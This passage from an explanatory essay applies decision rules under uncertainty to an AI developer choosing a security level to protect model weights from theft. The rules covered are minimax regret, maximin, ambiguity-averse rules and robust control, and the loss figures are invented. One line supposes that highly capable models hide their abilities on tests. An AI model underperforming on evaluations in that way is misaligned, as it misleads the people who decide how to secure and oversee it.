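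If everyone had taken the new drug, at least 42 per cent would have recovered, because that share of all patients took it and did recover. At most 82 per cent would have, if the new drug had also cured every patient who took the old one. The same reasoning gives 20 to 80 per cent for the old drug. Giving everyone the new drug could therefore be worse than giving everyone the old one by up to 38 percentage points, and the reverse choice could be worse by up to 62. Minimax regret selects the new drug because its largest regret is smaller. If the health service could split its patients, giving 62 per cent of them the new drug would reduce the largest regret to about 24 points. A developer can't split a single training run between two security levels, so it has to choose one.

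A developer might also make a plan that depends on evidence, such as choosing SL3 if tests on small models show nothing unusual and SL4 otherwise. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that people who choose such a plan by minimax regret may want to abandon it once they see the results. The plan, like a maximin choice, is the best one for the least favourable probabilities, and people may find those probabilities absurd once they are updated on the evidence.

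Lim and Park suggest checking for this. In the worked example, the least favourable probabilities before any test are about 90 per cent for C and 10 per cent for A, which few developers would accept. But the choice of SL4 doesn't depend on such extreme probabilities, since SL4 also has the lowest expected loss when the chance of C is only a little above the 2.8 per cent calculated earlier.

### Regret as a measure and as a feeling

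Manski treats "regret" as shorthand for how far a decision falls short of the best one available, and a developer can apply the rule without feeling any emotion. In the regret table, regret is measured in money, and most of it reflects harm to people outside the company.

Psychologists and economists also study regret as a feeling that people anticipate and try to avoid, which depends on finding out what would have happened otherwise. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) describes an experiment in which job recruits negotiated a signing bonus while holding an alternative of uncertain value. Some recruits would learn that value only if the negotiation failed. They were more likely to accept a low offer than recruits who would learn it either way, apparently because a deal spared them from learning that they could have done better.

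Bonanno then modifies Savage's rule to count regret only when the person will know that another option would have been better. In a small example with three options, the standard rule selects the second, but the modified rule selects the first because the person can't tell from its payoff whether it was a mistake.

For weight security, the modified rule would make a low security level look better to a developer that is less able to detect theft. A spy agency that copies a model's weights has good reason to hide the theft, so a developer with poor monitoring might never discover it or regret having chosen SL2, though the damage would be the same. A developer that wants to limit harm should therefore use Savage's measure, which counts the shortfall whether or not anyone learns of it.

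### How an unwanted option can change the choice

The best-known objection to the rule is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would choose. For example, if the damage in C rises to $760 billion, SL4's largest regret becomes $60 billion, in C, while SL5's remains $59 billion, in A, so the rule selects SL5.

Now suppose someone adds open release, which means publishing the weights. If the model is ordinary, the public gains $4 billion from free access, so the loss in A is −$4 billion. In B and C, anyone can misuse the model, so the full damage of $40 billion or $760 billion occurs. The largest regrets, in billions of dollars, become:

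| Option | Without open release | With open release |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 510 | 510 |
| SL3 | 359 | 359 |
| SL4 | 60 | **60** |
| SL5 | **59** | 64 |
| Open release | – | 662 |

The best possible result in A has improved from a loss of $1 billion to a gain of $4 billion, which raises SL5's regret there from $59 billion to $64 billion. The rule now selects SL4, even though open release is by far the worst option on the list and the outcomes of SL4 and SL5 haven't changed.

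The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect in 1954. He thought a reasonable rule should not let an undesirable option influence the choice among the others. An executive who wanted to avoid paying for SL5 could also exploit the defect, getting SL4 by asking the planning team to include open release for completeness. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding an option with suitable costs can make the rule choose any option that is strictly best in some scenario. On the original table, where the damage in C is $400 billion, adding open release would not displace SL4. Someone who wanted SL3 would have to invent an option that gains more than $151 billion in B, which would be hard to hide.

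Defenders reply that regret should depend on what was possible. If the developer could have published the model, and the public would have gained $4 billion, then spending $60 billion to protect it was a bigger mistake than if publishing had been impossible. Manski adds that inconsistency between different lists of options matters only if it makes someone worse off. As long as the rule selects a single option, the inconsistency never leads to one that another option matches in every outcome and beats in at least one.

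This defence explains why SL5's regret should rise, but not why the developer should change its level. Adding open release to the list doesn't change the consequences of choosing SL4 or SL5. The $4 billion was available only to a developer willing to risk $760 billion of damage in C, and a developer considering SL5 would not take that risk. Chernoff's objection is therefore the stronger argument for this decision. A developer that uses the rule should at least settle its list of options before calculating any regrets, and include only those it would seriously consider.

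Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, because extremely high or low costs have less influence on the median. With $760 billion of damage in C, adding open release still changes the choice from SL4 to SL3 under this version. Because open release does so badly in C, adding it raises the median loss there from about $308 billion to $457 billion. That is SL3's own loss, so SL3 no longer has any regret in C, while SL4 still costs $4.9 billion more than the median in A. Anderson and Zachary also prove that, with at least three options, a rule that combines ordinary regrets can avoid this problem completely only if it amounts to minimizing expected loss under some set of probabilities.

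### Stoye's axioms

If some dependence on the list is unavoidable, a developer may want to know how much it accepts by adopting the rule. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, identifies conditions that together allow only this rule. There are eight, as Anderson and Zachary count them, and two limit the influence of a new option:

- If all the existing options have the same result in every outcome, a new option can't change the choice unless the rule selects it.
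- If some existing option is at least as good as the new one in each outcome, the new one can't change the choice unless the rule selects it.

Adding open release made a difference because the second condition did not apply: open release was better than every existing option in A. If open release had gained nothing and lost $1 billion or more in A, adding it would have had no effect.

*Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition also rules out the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. A supplier could not make SL5 look better under minimax regret by also proposing a version of it that costs more and protects less.

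Another condition is symmetry, which prevents the developer from treating one outcome as more likely than another. A developer with no idea what a run will produce can accept this, but developers usually consider C much less likely than A before a run, so they can't. Stoye also requires that the preference between two options not reverse when each is mixed with the same chance of a third, a condition that maximin violates.

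### A study of climate policy

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies the rule to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It uses six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent a year. The most sensitive model predicts about 55 per cent more warming than the least sensitive one from the same emissions. The discount rate determines how much less a future cost counts than a present one, and economists have argued about the right rate for decades.

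Each pairing of a model with a rate is one possible state of the world, and there are 42 pairings. For each one, the researchers calculated the emissions cuts that would minimize the total cost of the cuts and the remaining climate damage. The options were these 42 policies and doing nothing. The researchers then calculated the regret of each option under every pairing and selected the one whose largest regret was smallest. Because the costs of cutting emissions and of warming are also uncertain, they repeated the exercise for nine combinations of the two.

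The selected policy was always one designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. In seven of the nine cases, it kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was right.

The rule favours a low discount rate because doing nothing causes much more regret when the rate is low. With middling cost estimates and one of the more sensitive models, doing nothing costs 0.79 per cent of the value of future world output at a 5 per cent discount rate, while the best policy costs 0.51 per cent. At 1 per cent, doing nothing costs 42 per cent and the best policy 3.5 per cent, so the regret is more than 100 times larger. But the rule didn't choose a policy designed for 1 per cent, the rate that calls for the deepest cuts, just as it doesn't choose SL5 in the worked example.

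The result depends on the range of rates. DeCanio and colleagues started at 1 per cent partly because their model has no solution at zero. The regret from doing too little is greatest at the lowest rates, so a different starting point could well have led to a different policy. They also assumed that governments would choose a path once and never revise it.

They suggest that minimax regret could help people with different values agree, because it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. It could do the same inside an AI company. Suppose the head of security is convinced the run will produce outcome C and wants SL5, while the head of research expects outcome A and wants SL2. SL4 would cost $6 billion more than SL5 by the head of security's estimates, and $5.1 billion more than SL2 by the head of research's. Both might accept SL4, but the rule would give their views equal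 weight even if one of them had much better evidence.

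## Choosing with a range of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't use forecasts, while minimizing expected loss relies on a single one. A developer with several forecasts, none of which it fully trusts, needs a rule that takes forecasts into account without relying on just one. Economists have proposed ambiguity-averse rules for this situation, many of them meant to explain the results of an experiment with coloured balls.

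### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the proportion in the other is unknown. You choose which urn to draw from, and you win $100 if you draw a particular colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the known proportion, whether the winning colour was red or black. No probabilities can explain both preferences. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the other urn, and preferring it when black wins implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

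A second version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | Exactly 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II, but bet IV to bet III. Yet bets III and IV are just bets I and II with the same prize for yellow added to each. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the conditions behind the case for expected loss, adding the same prize to both bets should not reverse the preference.

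The rules in the last two sections can't explain these choices either. Every bet pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank all four equally, and minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair equally. Ellsberg concluded that people were responding to the quality of their information, which he called its ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it all agrees. He expected the results of research and development to be ambiguous in this sense.

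He gathered these answers informally, many of them from fellow decision theorists. Some, including Paul Samuelson, followed the sure-thing principle. Others, including Savage himself, broke it and didn't want to change their answers after thinking it over. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reviewing the many experiments that followed, call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world. But Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that it seemed to disappear when people evaluated only the vague bet or only the clear one. Some of the aversion may therefore come from comparing the two bets.

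Answers to Ellsberg's urn questions show that careful people can treat a probability they are unsure of differently from one they are confident in, and consistently enough for a rule to describe their choices. That doesn't establish how a developer should choose a security level.

### Judging each level by its worst forecast

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed the best-known rule of this kind in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability distribution in a set and judges the option by the worst of these results. In Ellsberg's second urn, bet I has a one-third chance of winning and bet II might have no chance, so the rule selects I. Bet IV has a two-thirds chance and bet III might have only a one-third chance, so the rule selects IV.

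For a table of losses, the developer picks the level whose largest expected loss is smallest. Suppose its forecasters agree on a 9 per cent chance of outcome B, but their estimates for C range from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with A making up the rest. These figures are invented, like those in the loss table. The expected losses in billions of dollars are:

| Level | If C has a 0.5% chance | If C has a 5% chance |
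|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 4.3 | 18.7 |
| SL3 | **3.1** | 13.9 |
| SL4 | 6.9 | **10.4** |
| SL5 | 60.3 | 61.2 |

Every level does worse as C becomes more likely, so the 5 per cent forecast is the worst for all of them. The rule selects SL4.

In this example, the developer would make the same choice by believing the 5 per cent forecast and minimizing expected loss. The bottom of the range has no effect, and the top matters only because it is above 2.8 per cent, the point at which SL4's expected loss falls below SL3's. Ellsberg's bets are different because the worst distribution for bet II has no black balls and the worst for bet III has no yellow ones, and no single forecast can reproduce both choices.

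Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from six conditions on a person's preferences, two of them unusual. One of these, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a random mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. The reason can be seen with the unknown urn, where a bet on red or on black might have any chance of winning. But someone who tosses a coin to choose the colour has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

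The other condition is *certainty-independence*. If someone prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it when each is mixed with the same chance of the same certain result. The usual condition for expected utility also applies when the result mixed in is uncertain. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that part because an uncertain result can hedge one option and not the other, as the prize for yellow does in Ellsberg's urn.

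"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if judging each option by its worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions, and that only one closed, convex set fits those choices. But the proof derives the set from preferences, so a developer can't use it to decide which forecasts to include.

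The rule's result for the loss table is also not clear-cut. Choosing SL3 costs $3.4 billion more than choosing SL4 if the 5 per cent forecast is right, but $3.7 billion less if the 0.5 per cent forecast is right. A developer that wanted to minimise regret across the two forecasts would therefore narrowly prefer SL3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects SL4 because it compares the options only in their worst case, which for both is the 5 per cent forecast.

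### Mixing the best forecast with the worst case

Ellsberg thought that relying on the worst distribution alone would throw away evidence. The rule he proposed, based on work by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, also uses the decision-maker's best estimate. In terms of losses, each option's score is

*(1 − e) × expected loss under the best forecast + e × worst expected loss*,

where *e* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the decision-maker has less confidence in the forecast.

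Statisticians speak of *contamination* when the worst expected loss covers every possible distribution, as if a share *e* of the forecast had been replaced by something unknown. The worst distribution then puts all its weight on the worst outcome, so the worst expected loss is simply the largest loss in the row. With the forecast of 90, 9 and 1 per cent for A, B and C, and *e* at 5 per cent, SL3's score is 0.95 × 4.30 + 0.05 × 241, or about $16.1 billion. SL4's is 0.95 × 7.25 + 0.05 × 86, or about $11.2 billion. Repeating this for other weights gives:

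| Weight *e* on the worst case | Selected level |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.9% | SL3 |
| About 1.9% to 90% | SL4 |
| Above about 90% | SL5 |

A developer that minimizes expected loss therefore selects SL3 only if it puts more than 98 per cent of the weight on its forecast. This threshold is high because the rule assigns all the remaining weight to outcome C, so it is weaker evidence against SL3 than it may seem. At the switching value, the developer acts as if C had a 2.8 per cent chance.

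Ellsberg wanted people to exclude the distributions they found unreasonable and take the worst of the rest. If the reasonable forecasts for C run from 0.5 to 5 per cent, the worst expected losses are the $13.9 billion and $10.4 billion in the earlier table, and SL4 replaces SL3 only when *e* exceeds about 46 per cent. Excluding the unreasonable forecasts raises the switching value from 1.9 to about 46 per cent, so a developer can't pick a value for *e* until it has decided which forecasts are reasonable.

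He anticipated the objection that this counts bad outcomes twice. The best forecast already includes the chance of C, weighted by all the evidence, so someone who trusts her evidence should simply use that forecast. He imagines her replying that she knows the forecast is based on little evidence. She would use it to bet pennies, but when the stakes are high she prefers options whose expected results don't depend much on which reasonable forecast is right, provided they don't give up too much expected value under the best forecast.

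SL4 meets the first part of that description, since its expected loss varies by $3.6 billion across the range, while SL3's varies by $10.8 billion. Whether it meets the second part depends on whether the developer is willing to pay an extra $2.95 billion under the best forecast. The complaint still applies if the developer's forecast was already cautious. A team that had raised its estimate of C from 0.5 to 1 per cent "to be safe" would be adding a second margin without noticing, so it should remove the first before applying the rule.

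### Penalizing disagreement between forecasts

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) offers a rule that uses every forecast in the set. In one example, a manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different answers, and has some idea of how credible each expert is.

To apply the rule to losses, the developer first calculates a level's expected loss under each forecast. It then transforms these expected losses with a function that rises more and more steeply, which gives high losses disproportionate weight. Finally, it averages the results, weighting each forecast by its credibility. If the function is a straight line, the rule is the same as minimizing expected loss under the weighted average forecast. The more the function curves, the more the rule penalizes a level whose expected loss varies between forecasts.

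Suppose the developer finds the 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent forecasts for C equally credible, and squares each expected loss before averaging:

| Level | Average expected loss ($ billion) | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 11.48 | 183.4 |
| SL3 | **8.50** | 101.3 |
| SL4 | 8.65 | **78.0** |
| SL5 | 60.73 | 3,688 |

SL3 has the lower average expected loss, so a developer that ignored the disagreement would choose it. Squaring the expected losses before averaging them makes SL4 the better choice. Taking the square roots of those averages converts them back into dollars. SL3 is then as bad as a known expected loss of $10.1 billion, and SL4 is as bad as one of $8.8 billion.

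The averages are so close that almost any aversion to ambiguity would lead to SL4, even if the developer raised the losses to a power of only 1.1 instead of squaring them. The effect of squaring is clearer from how much weight the 5 per cent forecast needs before the developer chooses SL4. A developer minimizing expected loss would have to give that forecast more than about 52 per cent of the weight. With squaring, about 31 per cent is enough.

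With squaring, however, a loss that is the same at every level can change which level is selected. If the table included an unavoidable loss of $100 billion at every level, squaring would select SL3. Klibanoff and colleagues also describe an exponential version that avoids this problem. It averages *e^(αL)*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, *L* is the expected loss in billions of dollars and *α* measures aversion to ambiguity. Adding a constant to every loss multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. SL4 is best in this example for any *α* above about 0.012.

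One explanation for the extra caution compares two kinds of probability. A manager may think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but that number is a rougher guess than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, so she may want to act more cautiously on it. Someone could object that the two probabilities should be treated alike, since a poor guess might as easily be too high as too low. The rule doesn't refute this objection, but it gives people who disagree with it a consistent way to act.

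Klibanoff and colleagues also point out a weakness in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Its set of distributions can reflect both what someone believes and how cautious she is. If a head of security proposes a range that goes up to 5 per cent and a head of research proposes one that stops at 2 per cent, their colleagues can't tell whether the two read the evidence differently or one is just more cautious. The smooth rule represents beliefs with the weights and caution with the curve, so a company can debate each separately. If the set reflects only beliefs, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the extreme case of the smooth rule, with infinite aversion to ambiguity.

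This separation requires the developer to give each forecast a weight, which is hard if it distrusts probabilities. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the rule a new foundation and studied the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That belief is reasonable for an urn, since anyone can keep drawing balls, but a developer may never find out which forecaster was right about C.

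### Robust control

Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or factories know that their mathematical model is only approximate, so they look for controls that work tolerably even if the model is somewhat wrong. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, brought this approach to economics and connected it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The decision-maker has one reference forecast and fears that the truth is a distorted version of it. She considers the distortions that would hurt her most, within a limit on how far they can stray from the reference.

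One way to do this is to charge a penalty for distance. For each security level, the developer looks for the alternative forecast *q* that maximizes

*expected loss under q − θ × distance of q from the reference*,

and picks the level where this maximum is smallest. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over the outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability in the reference forecast. It is zero when the two forecasts agree. Raising the chance of C from 1 to 5 per cent, at the expense of A, gives a relative entropy of about 0.04. If *θ* is $100 billion, the penalty for that change is about $4.1 billion. SL3's expected loss rises by $9.6 billion, so the developer has to take the change seriously.

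With *θ* at $100 billion, the full calculation gives scores of about $11.4 billion for SL3 and $7.7 billion for SL4. The chance of C in the most damaging forecast is about 10 per cent at SL3 but only about 2 per cent at SL4, because the losses in C are smaller at SL4 and don't justify a large penalty.

SL3 is best when *θ* is above about $156 billion, SL4 when it is between about $5 billion and $156 billion, and SL5 when it is below about $5 billion. A large *θ* means the developer trusts its reference forecast, but few people could say whether their level of trust corresponds to a *θ* of $100 billion or $200 billion. The method is more useful when a developer has one carefully built forecast and wants to know how wrong it could safely be. If several teams have built different forecasts, the developer would have to pick one as the reference, which makes the method less useful.

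### Choosing the set of forecasts

All these rules depend heavily on which forecasts the developer considers. Ellsberg proposed keeping a distribution if the evidence doesn't let you confidently rule it out, or if you might almost as well have chosen it yourself. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest drawing distributions from the opinions of different experts, or from a single model with uncertain parameters, for instance by using all the values within a 95 per cent confidence interval. A developer could do both, for example by asking several teams for independent forecasts and running its own projection once with METR's faster growth rate and once with the slower one.

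Before collecting evidence, the developer should work out where disagreement about the probabilities would change its decision. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when probabilities are unknown but the results have known limits. A cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worthwhile anywhere in that range. Similarly, if outcome C has a 1 per cent chance, SL3 has the lowest expected loss whether outcome B has a 2 per cent or a 20 per cent chance. The two teams in the first section who disagreed by that much about dangerous cyber skills could both accept SL3, and further work on that forecast would not help set the default level.

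For C, the developer needs to know whether it can rule out a chance above 2.8 per cent. Widening the set beyond that point has little effect for a long time. These are the largest expected losses, in billions of dollars, as the top of the range rises:

| Highest chance of C in the set | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | **4.3** | 7.3 | 60.4 |
| 5% | 18.7 | 13.9 | **10.4** | 61.2 |
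| 20% | 66.5 | 49.9 | **22.4** | 64.2 |
| 50% | 162.2 | 121.8 | **46.4** | 70.2 |
| 91% | 293.0 | 220.1 | 79.2 | **78.4** |
| 100% | 320.0 | 241.0 | 86.0 | **80.0** |

The first five rows keep B at 9 per cent. The last row allows every possible distribution, so its figures are the largest losses in the original table and the rule becomes ordinary maximin. A developer that keeps adding forecasts because it can't quite disprove them will eventually be using maximin and ignoring all its evidence. But it would have to take seriously a forecast of about 90 per cent before it chose SL5.

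Because Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule depends only on the worst forecast, one outlier can decide the choice between SL3 and SL4. If nine forecasters put C at 1 per cent and a tenth at 4 per cent, the rule selects SL4. That may be right if the tenth knows something about the new training method, but the tenth may also be the least careful person in the group, or someone who wants SL4 and knows how the rule works. To reduce this risk, the developer can require each forecaster to give reasons and a record of past forecasts, and can fix the set of forecasts before anyone calculates which level it leads to. The developer could also use the smooth rule. With a tenth of the weight on the 4 per cent forecast and squared losses, SL3 remains the best level.

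Doubts about theft probabilities can have the opposite effect. The developer could include the view of the pessimists among RAND's experts in its set by allowing for a theft probability of 0.8 in C at every level. With C at 5 per cent, the largest expected losses would then be $18.7 billion at SL2, $17.9 billion at SL3, $22.4 billion at SL4 and $76.2 billion at SL5. The rule would select SL3, because in the worst case the extra money spent on SL4 buys almost nothing.

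Ellsberg noticed that his rule similarly favours familiar options, whose risks people think they know, over innovations with ambiguous results. With SL4, the developer relies less on its capability forecast but more on defences that have little public record against capable states. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports SL4 only if the developer is more confident that SL4 works than it is in its forecast of what the training run will produce. Having skilled teams try to break into the system could provide some of that confidence.

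### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who counts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, including avoiding information and letting irrelevant sunk costs affect decisions.

Ellsberg's second urn shows how both can arise. Suppose someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule holds bet IV, which wins on black or yellow and has a two-thirds chance. After the draw, a friend offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow and then let her switch to bet III, which wins on red or yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. Red now has at least a one-third chance and black might have none, so she will switch to III. Before hearing anything, though, she considers III worse because its chance of winning might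 be only one-third. If she knows that she will switch, and the prize is $100, she should be willing to pay up to $33 to stop her friend from telling her.

She could avoid this by sticking to her plan and betting on black. But her choice between red and black would then depend on the prize for yellow, which she can no longer win. Someone offered the same two bets who had never had a chance at that prize would choose red. Trying to be consistent can therefore lead an ambiguity-averse person to let a sunk cost, or in this case a lost prize, affect her choice.

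A developer could face the same difficulty. Suppose two teams agree that C has a 2 per cent chance and B a 9 per cent chance. The developer can test some small models before the run, and both teams think a high score is as likely as a low one. One team thinks a high score would raise the chance of C to 3.9 per cent and a low score would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The other suspects that the most capable models hide their abilities, so it would swap these two figures.

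Without the test, the developer chooses SL3, at an expected loss of $6.7 billion. After the test, one of the teams will put C at 3.9 per cent whatever the score, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects SL4 either way. Before the test, both teams agree that choosing SL4 every time has an expected loss of $8.0 billion. The developer would therefore do better to pay up to about $1.3 billion to avoid the test, even though the test is free. A developer that averaged the teams' views would still put C at 2 per cent after either score, so the test would neither help nor harm it. Lim and Park found similar reversals with minimax regret.

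One reply is to choose a set that prevents such conflicts. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* discusses a method that Epstein and Schneider published in 2003, which requires the set to include every combination of the forecasts for the test result and the forecasts that would follow it. In the example, the set would have to include a forecast of 3.9 per cent after both a high score and a low one. The developer would then choose SL4 both before and after the test, and would have no reason to avoid the test. However, the set would contain a forecast that both teams reject. The method also requires the developer to know in advance what information will arrive and when, and penalties based on relative entropy create further difficulties.

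A simpler remedy is to choose a complete plan before the test and keep to it. Both teams would agree to use SL3 whatever the score, which is also a good reason not to pay for a test whose meaning they dispute. But the plan would be hard to keep, because once the score arrived, one team would sincerely believe that the developer was running a 3.9 per cent risk with too little protection, and the company would have to overrule that team.

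Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that beliefs in these models have little to do with what economists normally mean by the word. Defenders answer that the ordinary notion requires a single probability distribution but doesn't explain where a person should get one. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey models that drop this requirement. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein partly agree with the defenders. They credit the pioneers of the field with exposing important weaknesses in the standard approach, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. For example, a developer that averages its teams' views will be consistent, but the average may still be a poor forecast.

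Ellsberg defended his rule by arguing that people who follow it don't choose options that are worse in every outcome, and he saw no obvious reason why they should do worse in the long run. That doesn't answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, because a person who pays to avoid useful information could have foreseen the loss. The examples matter most for a developer that receives evidence in stages and can change the security level each time, and less for one that has to commit to a building or a hardware order before any tests are possible.

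*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that the evidence can settle from those left to judgment. One option is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively better if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's. When C ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent, SL3 always has a lower expected loss than SL2, and SL4 always has a lower expected loss than SL5, so nobody who accepts the range and the loss table can defend SL2 or SL5. Only the choice between SL3 and SL4 depends on whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and choosing wrongly between them would add at most $3.7 billion to the expected loss.

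## Selecting a rule and testing the level it gives

From the same invented loss table, minimizing expected loss selects SL3, minimax regret selects SL4 and maximin selects SL5. A developer that has to settle on one level can work through five steps:

1. Remove every level that can't be ready when training starts.
2. Remove every level that does worse than another remaining level in every outcome.
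3. Apply the rules to the levels that are left.
4. Where the rules disagree, find the input responsible.
5. Record the choice and the evidence that would change it.

### Removing levels before applying the rules

The first two steps need no forecast, but their order matters. If SL5 cost only $5 billion, it would do better than SL4 in every outcome, so a developer that began with the second step would delete SL4. If the developer then found that it couldn't build SL5 in time, its strongest remaining level would be SL3, even though it could have built SL4.

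A developer that still wants SL5 can add a row for waiting until it is ready. If a year's delay costs $50 billion, the figure used earlier, waiting a year and then training at SL5 would lose $110 billion in A, $112 billion in B and $130 billion in C. SL4 does better in all three, so the second step removes the new row.

The second step should also remove a level that ties with another in some outcomes and does worse in the rest, because the two may score the same under maximin. For example, if two designs for SL5 both lost $80 billion in C, but one lost $60 billion in A and the other lost $70 billion, maximin would rank them equally.

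For a run that starts soon, the first step removes SL5. Maximin then selects SL4, whose largest loss is $86 billion, against $241 billion for SL3. Minimax regret also selects SL4, whose largest regret is now the $5.1 billion it would waste on an ordinary model, against $155 billion for SL3. Expected loss still selects SL3, because removing one level doesn't change the expected loss of the others. The developer now only has to choose between SL3 and SL4.

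### Finding the input behind a disagreement

The developer can look for the input responsible by calculating switching values, the input values at which a rule changes its selected level. For the expected-loss rule, one switching value is the 2.8 per cent chance of C found earlier. SL4's cost is also worth testing, since nobody has published a price for it.

Under the forecast of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, SL3's expected loss is $4.30 billion. SL4's expected loss is its cost plus $1.25 billion in expected damage from theft. SL4 is therefore the better level if it costs less than $3.05 billion, about half the assumed $6 billion.

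Minimax regret is much less sensitive to SL4's cost. In outcome C, the expected theft damage at SL4 is $80 billion, which happens to equal SL5's total loss, so SL4's largest regret is its cost. SL5's largest regret is $59 billion, so the rule selects SL4 as long as SL4 costs less than that. Maximin selects SL5 unless SL4 is free, because any cost makes SL4's total loss in outcome C higher than SL5's.

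These are the highest costs at which each rule selects SL4, in billions of dollars, with everything else fixed:

| Rule | With SL5 available | Without SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, with C at 1% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Worst forecast, with C between 0.5% and 5% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Minimax regret | 59 | 81 |
| Maximin | None | 161 |

A developer using minimax regret would choose the same level even if SL4 cost nine times its estimate, so it has little reason to pay for more precise quotes. A developer minimizing expected loss should examine the cost more closely, especially how much of it later runs would share. Suppose $4 billion of the $6 billion pays for equipment and the other $2 billion is research time lost in every run. If four runs used the equipment, SL4 would cost $3 billion per run, just low enough for it to minimize expected loss.

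When SL5 is an option, the level that maximin gives depends on how well SL4 works rather than on what SL4 costs. A developer using maximin would therefore learn more from testing SL4's defences than from getting price quotes.

Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that change which level is better. If C had a 2 per cent chance and SL4 cost $4.5 billion, neither figure would pass its switching value, but together they would make SL4 the better level. This is because each percentage point added to the chance of C raises the highest cost worth paying for SL4 by about $1.6 billion. The developer should therefore also vary the most uncertain inputs in pairs.

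### What each rule gives up

If the rules still disagree once the developer has checked its inputs, it has to choose between the rules themselves. The mathematician John Milnor offered a way to compare them. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules for decisions without probabilities by listing conditions, or axioms, that a good rule might satisfy. All the rules below satisfy some of them, such as never choosing an option that is worse than another in every outcome. They differ on these four:

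- **Symmetry:** relabelling the outcomes makes no difference, so the rule treats none as more likely than another.
- **New options:** adding an option doesn't change how the rule ranks the others.
- **Unavoidable losses:** adding the same loss to every option in one outcome doesn't change the choice.
- **Divided outcomes:** splitting an outcome into two with identical losses doesn't change the choice.

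| Rule | Symmetry | New options | Unavoidable losses | Divided outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, own forecast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected loss, equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Hurwicz's rule | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Worst forecast in a range | No | Yes | **No** | Yes |

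The two rules that use forecasts fail symmetry by design, because forecasts treat some outcomes as more likely than others. They pass the last test provided the developer divides an outcome's probability between the two parts it is split into. Maximin failed earlier, when a $400 billion loss that no security level could prevent switched its choice from SL5 to SL2. Minimax regret failed when adding open release as an option changed its choice between SL4 and SL5.

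Equal probabilities fail the last test because splitting an outcome makes it more likely. Suppose the developer splits C into models that also have dangerous cyber skills and models that don't, with the same losses for both. Each of the four outcomes now has a 25 per cent chance, so the total chance of C rises from a third to a half, whereas splitting A earlier lowered it. The expected loss rises from $34.0 billion to $47.0 billion at SL4, and from $67.3 billion to $70.5 billion at SL5.

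SL4 is still the better level with four outcomes, but it wouldn't be if SL5 cost $35 billion instead of $60 billion. SL4 would then be better with three outcomes, at $34.0 billion against $42.3 billion for SL5, but worse with four, at $47.0 billion against $45.5 billion.

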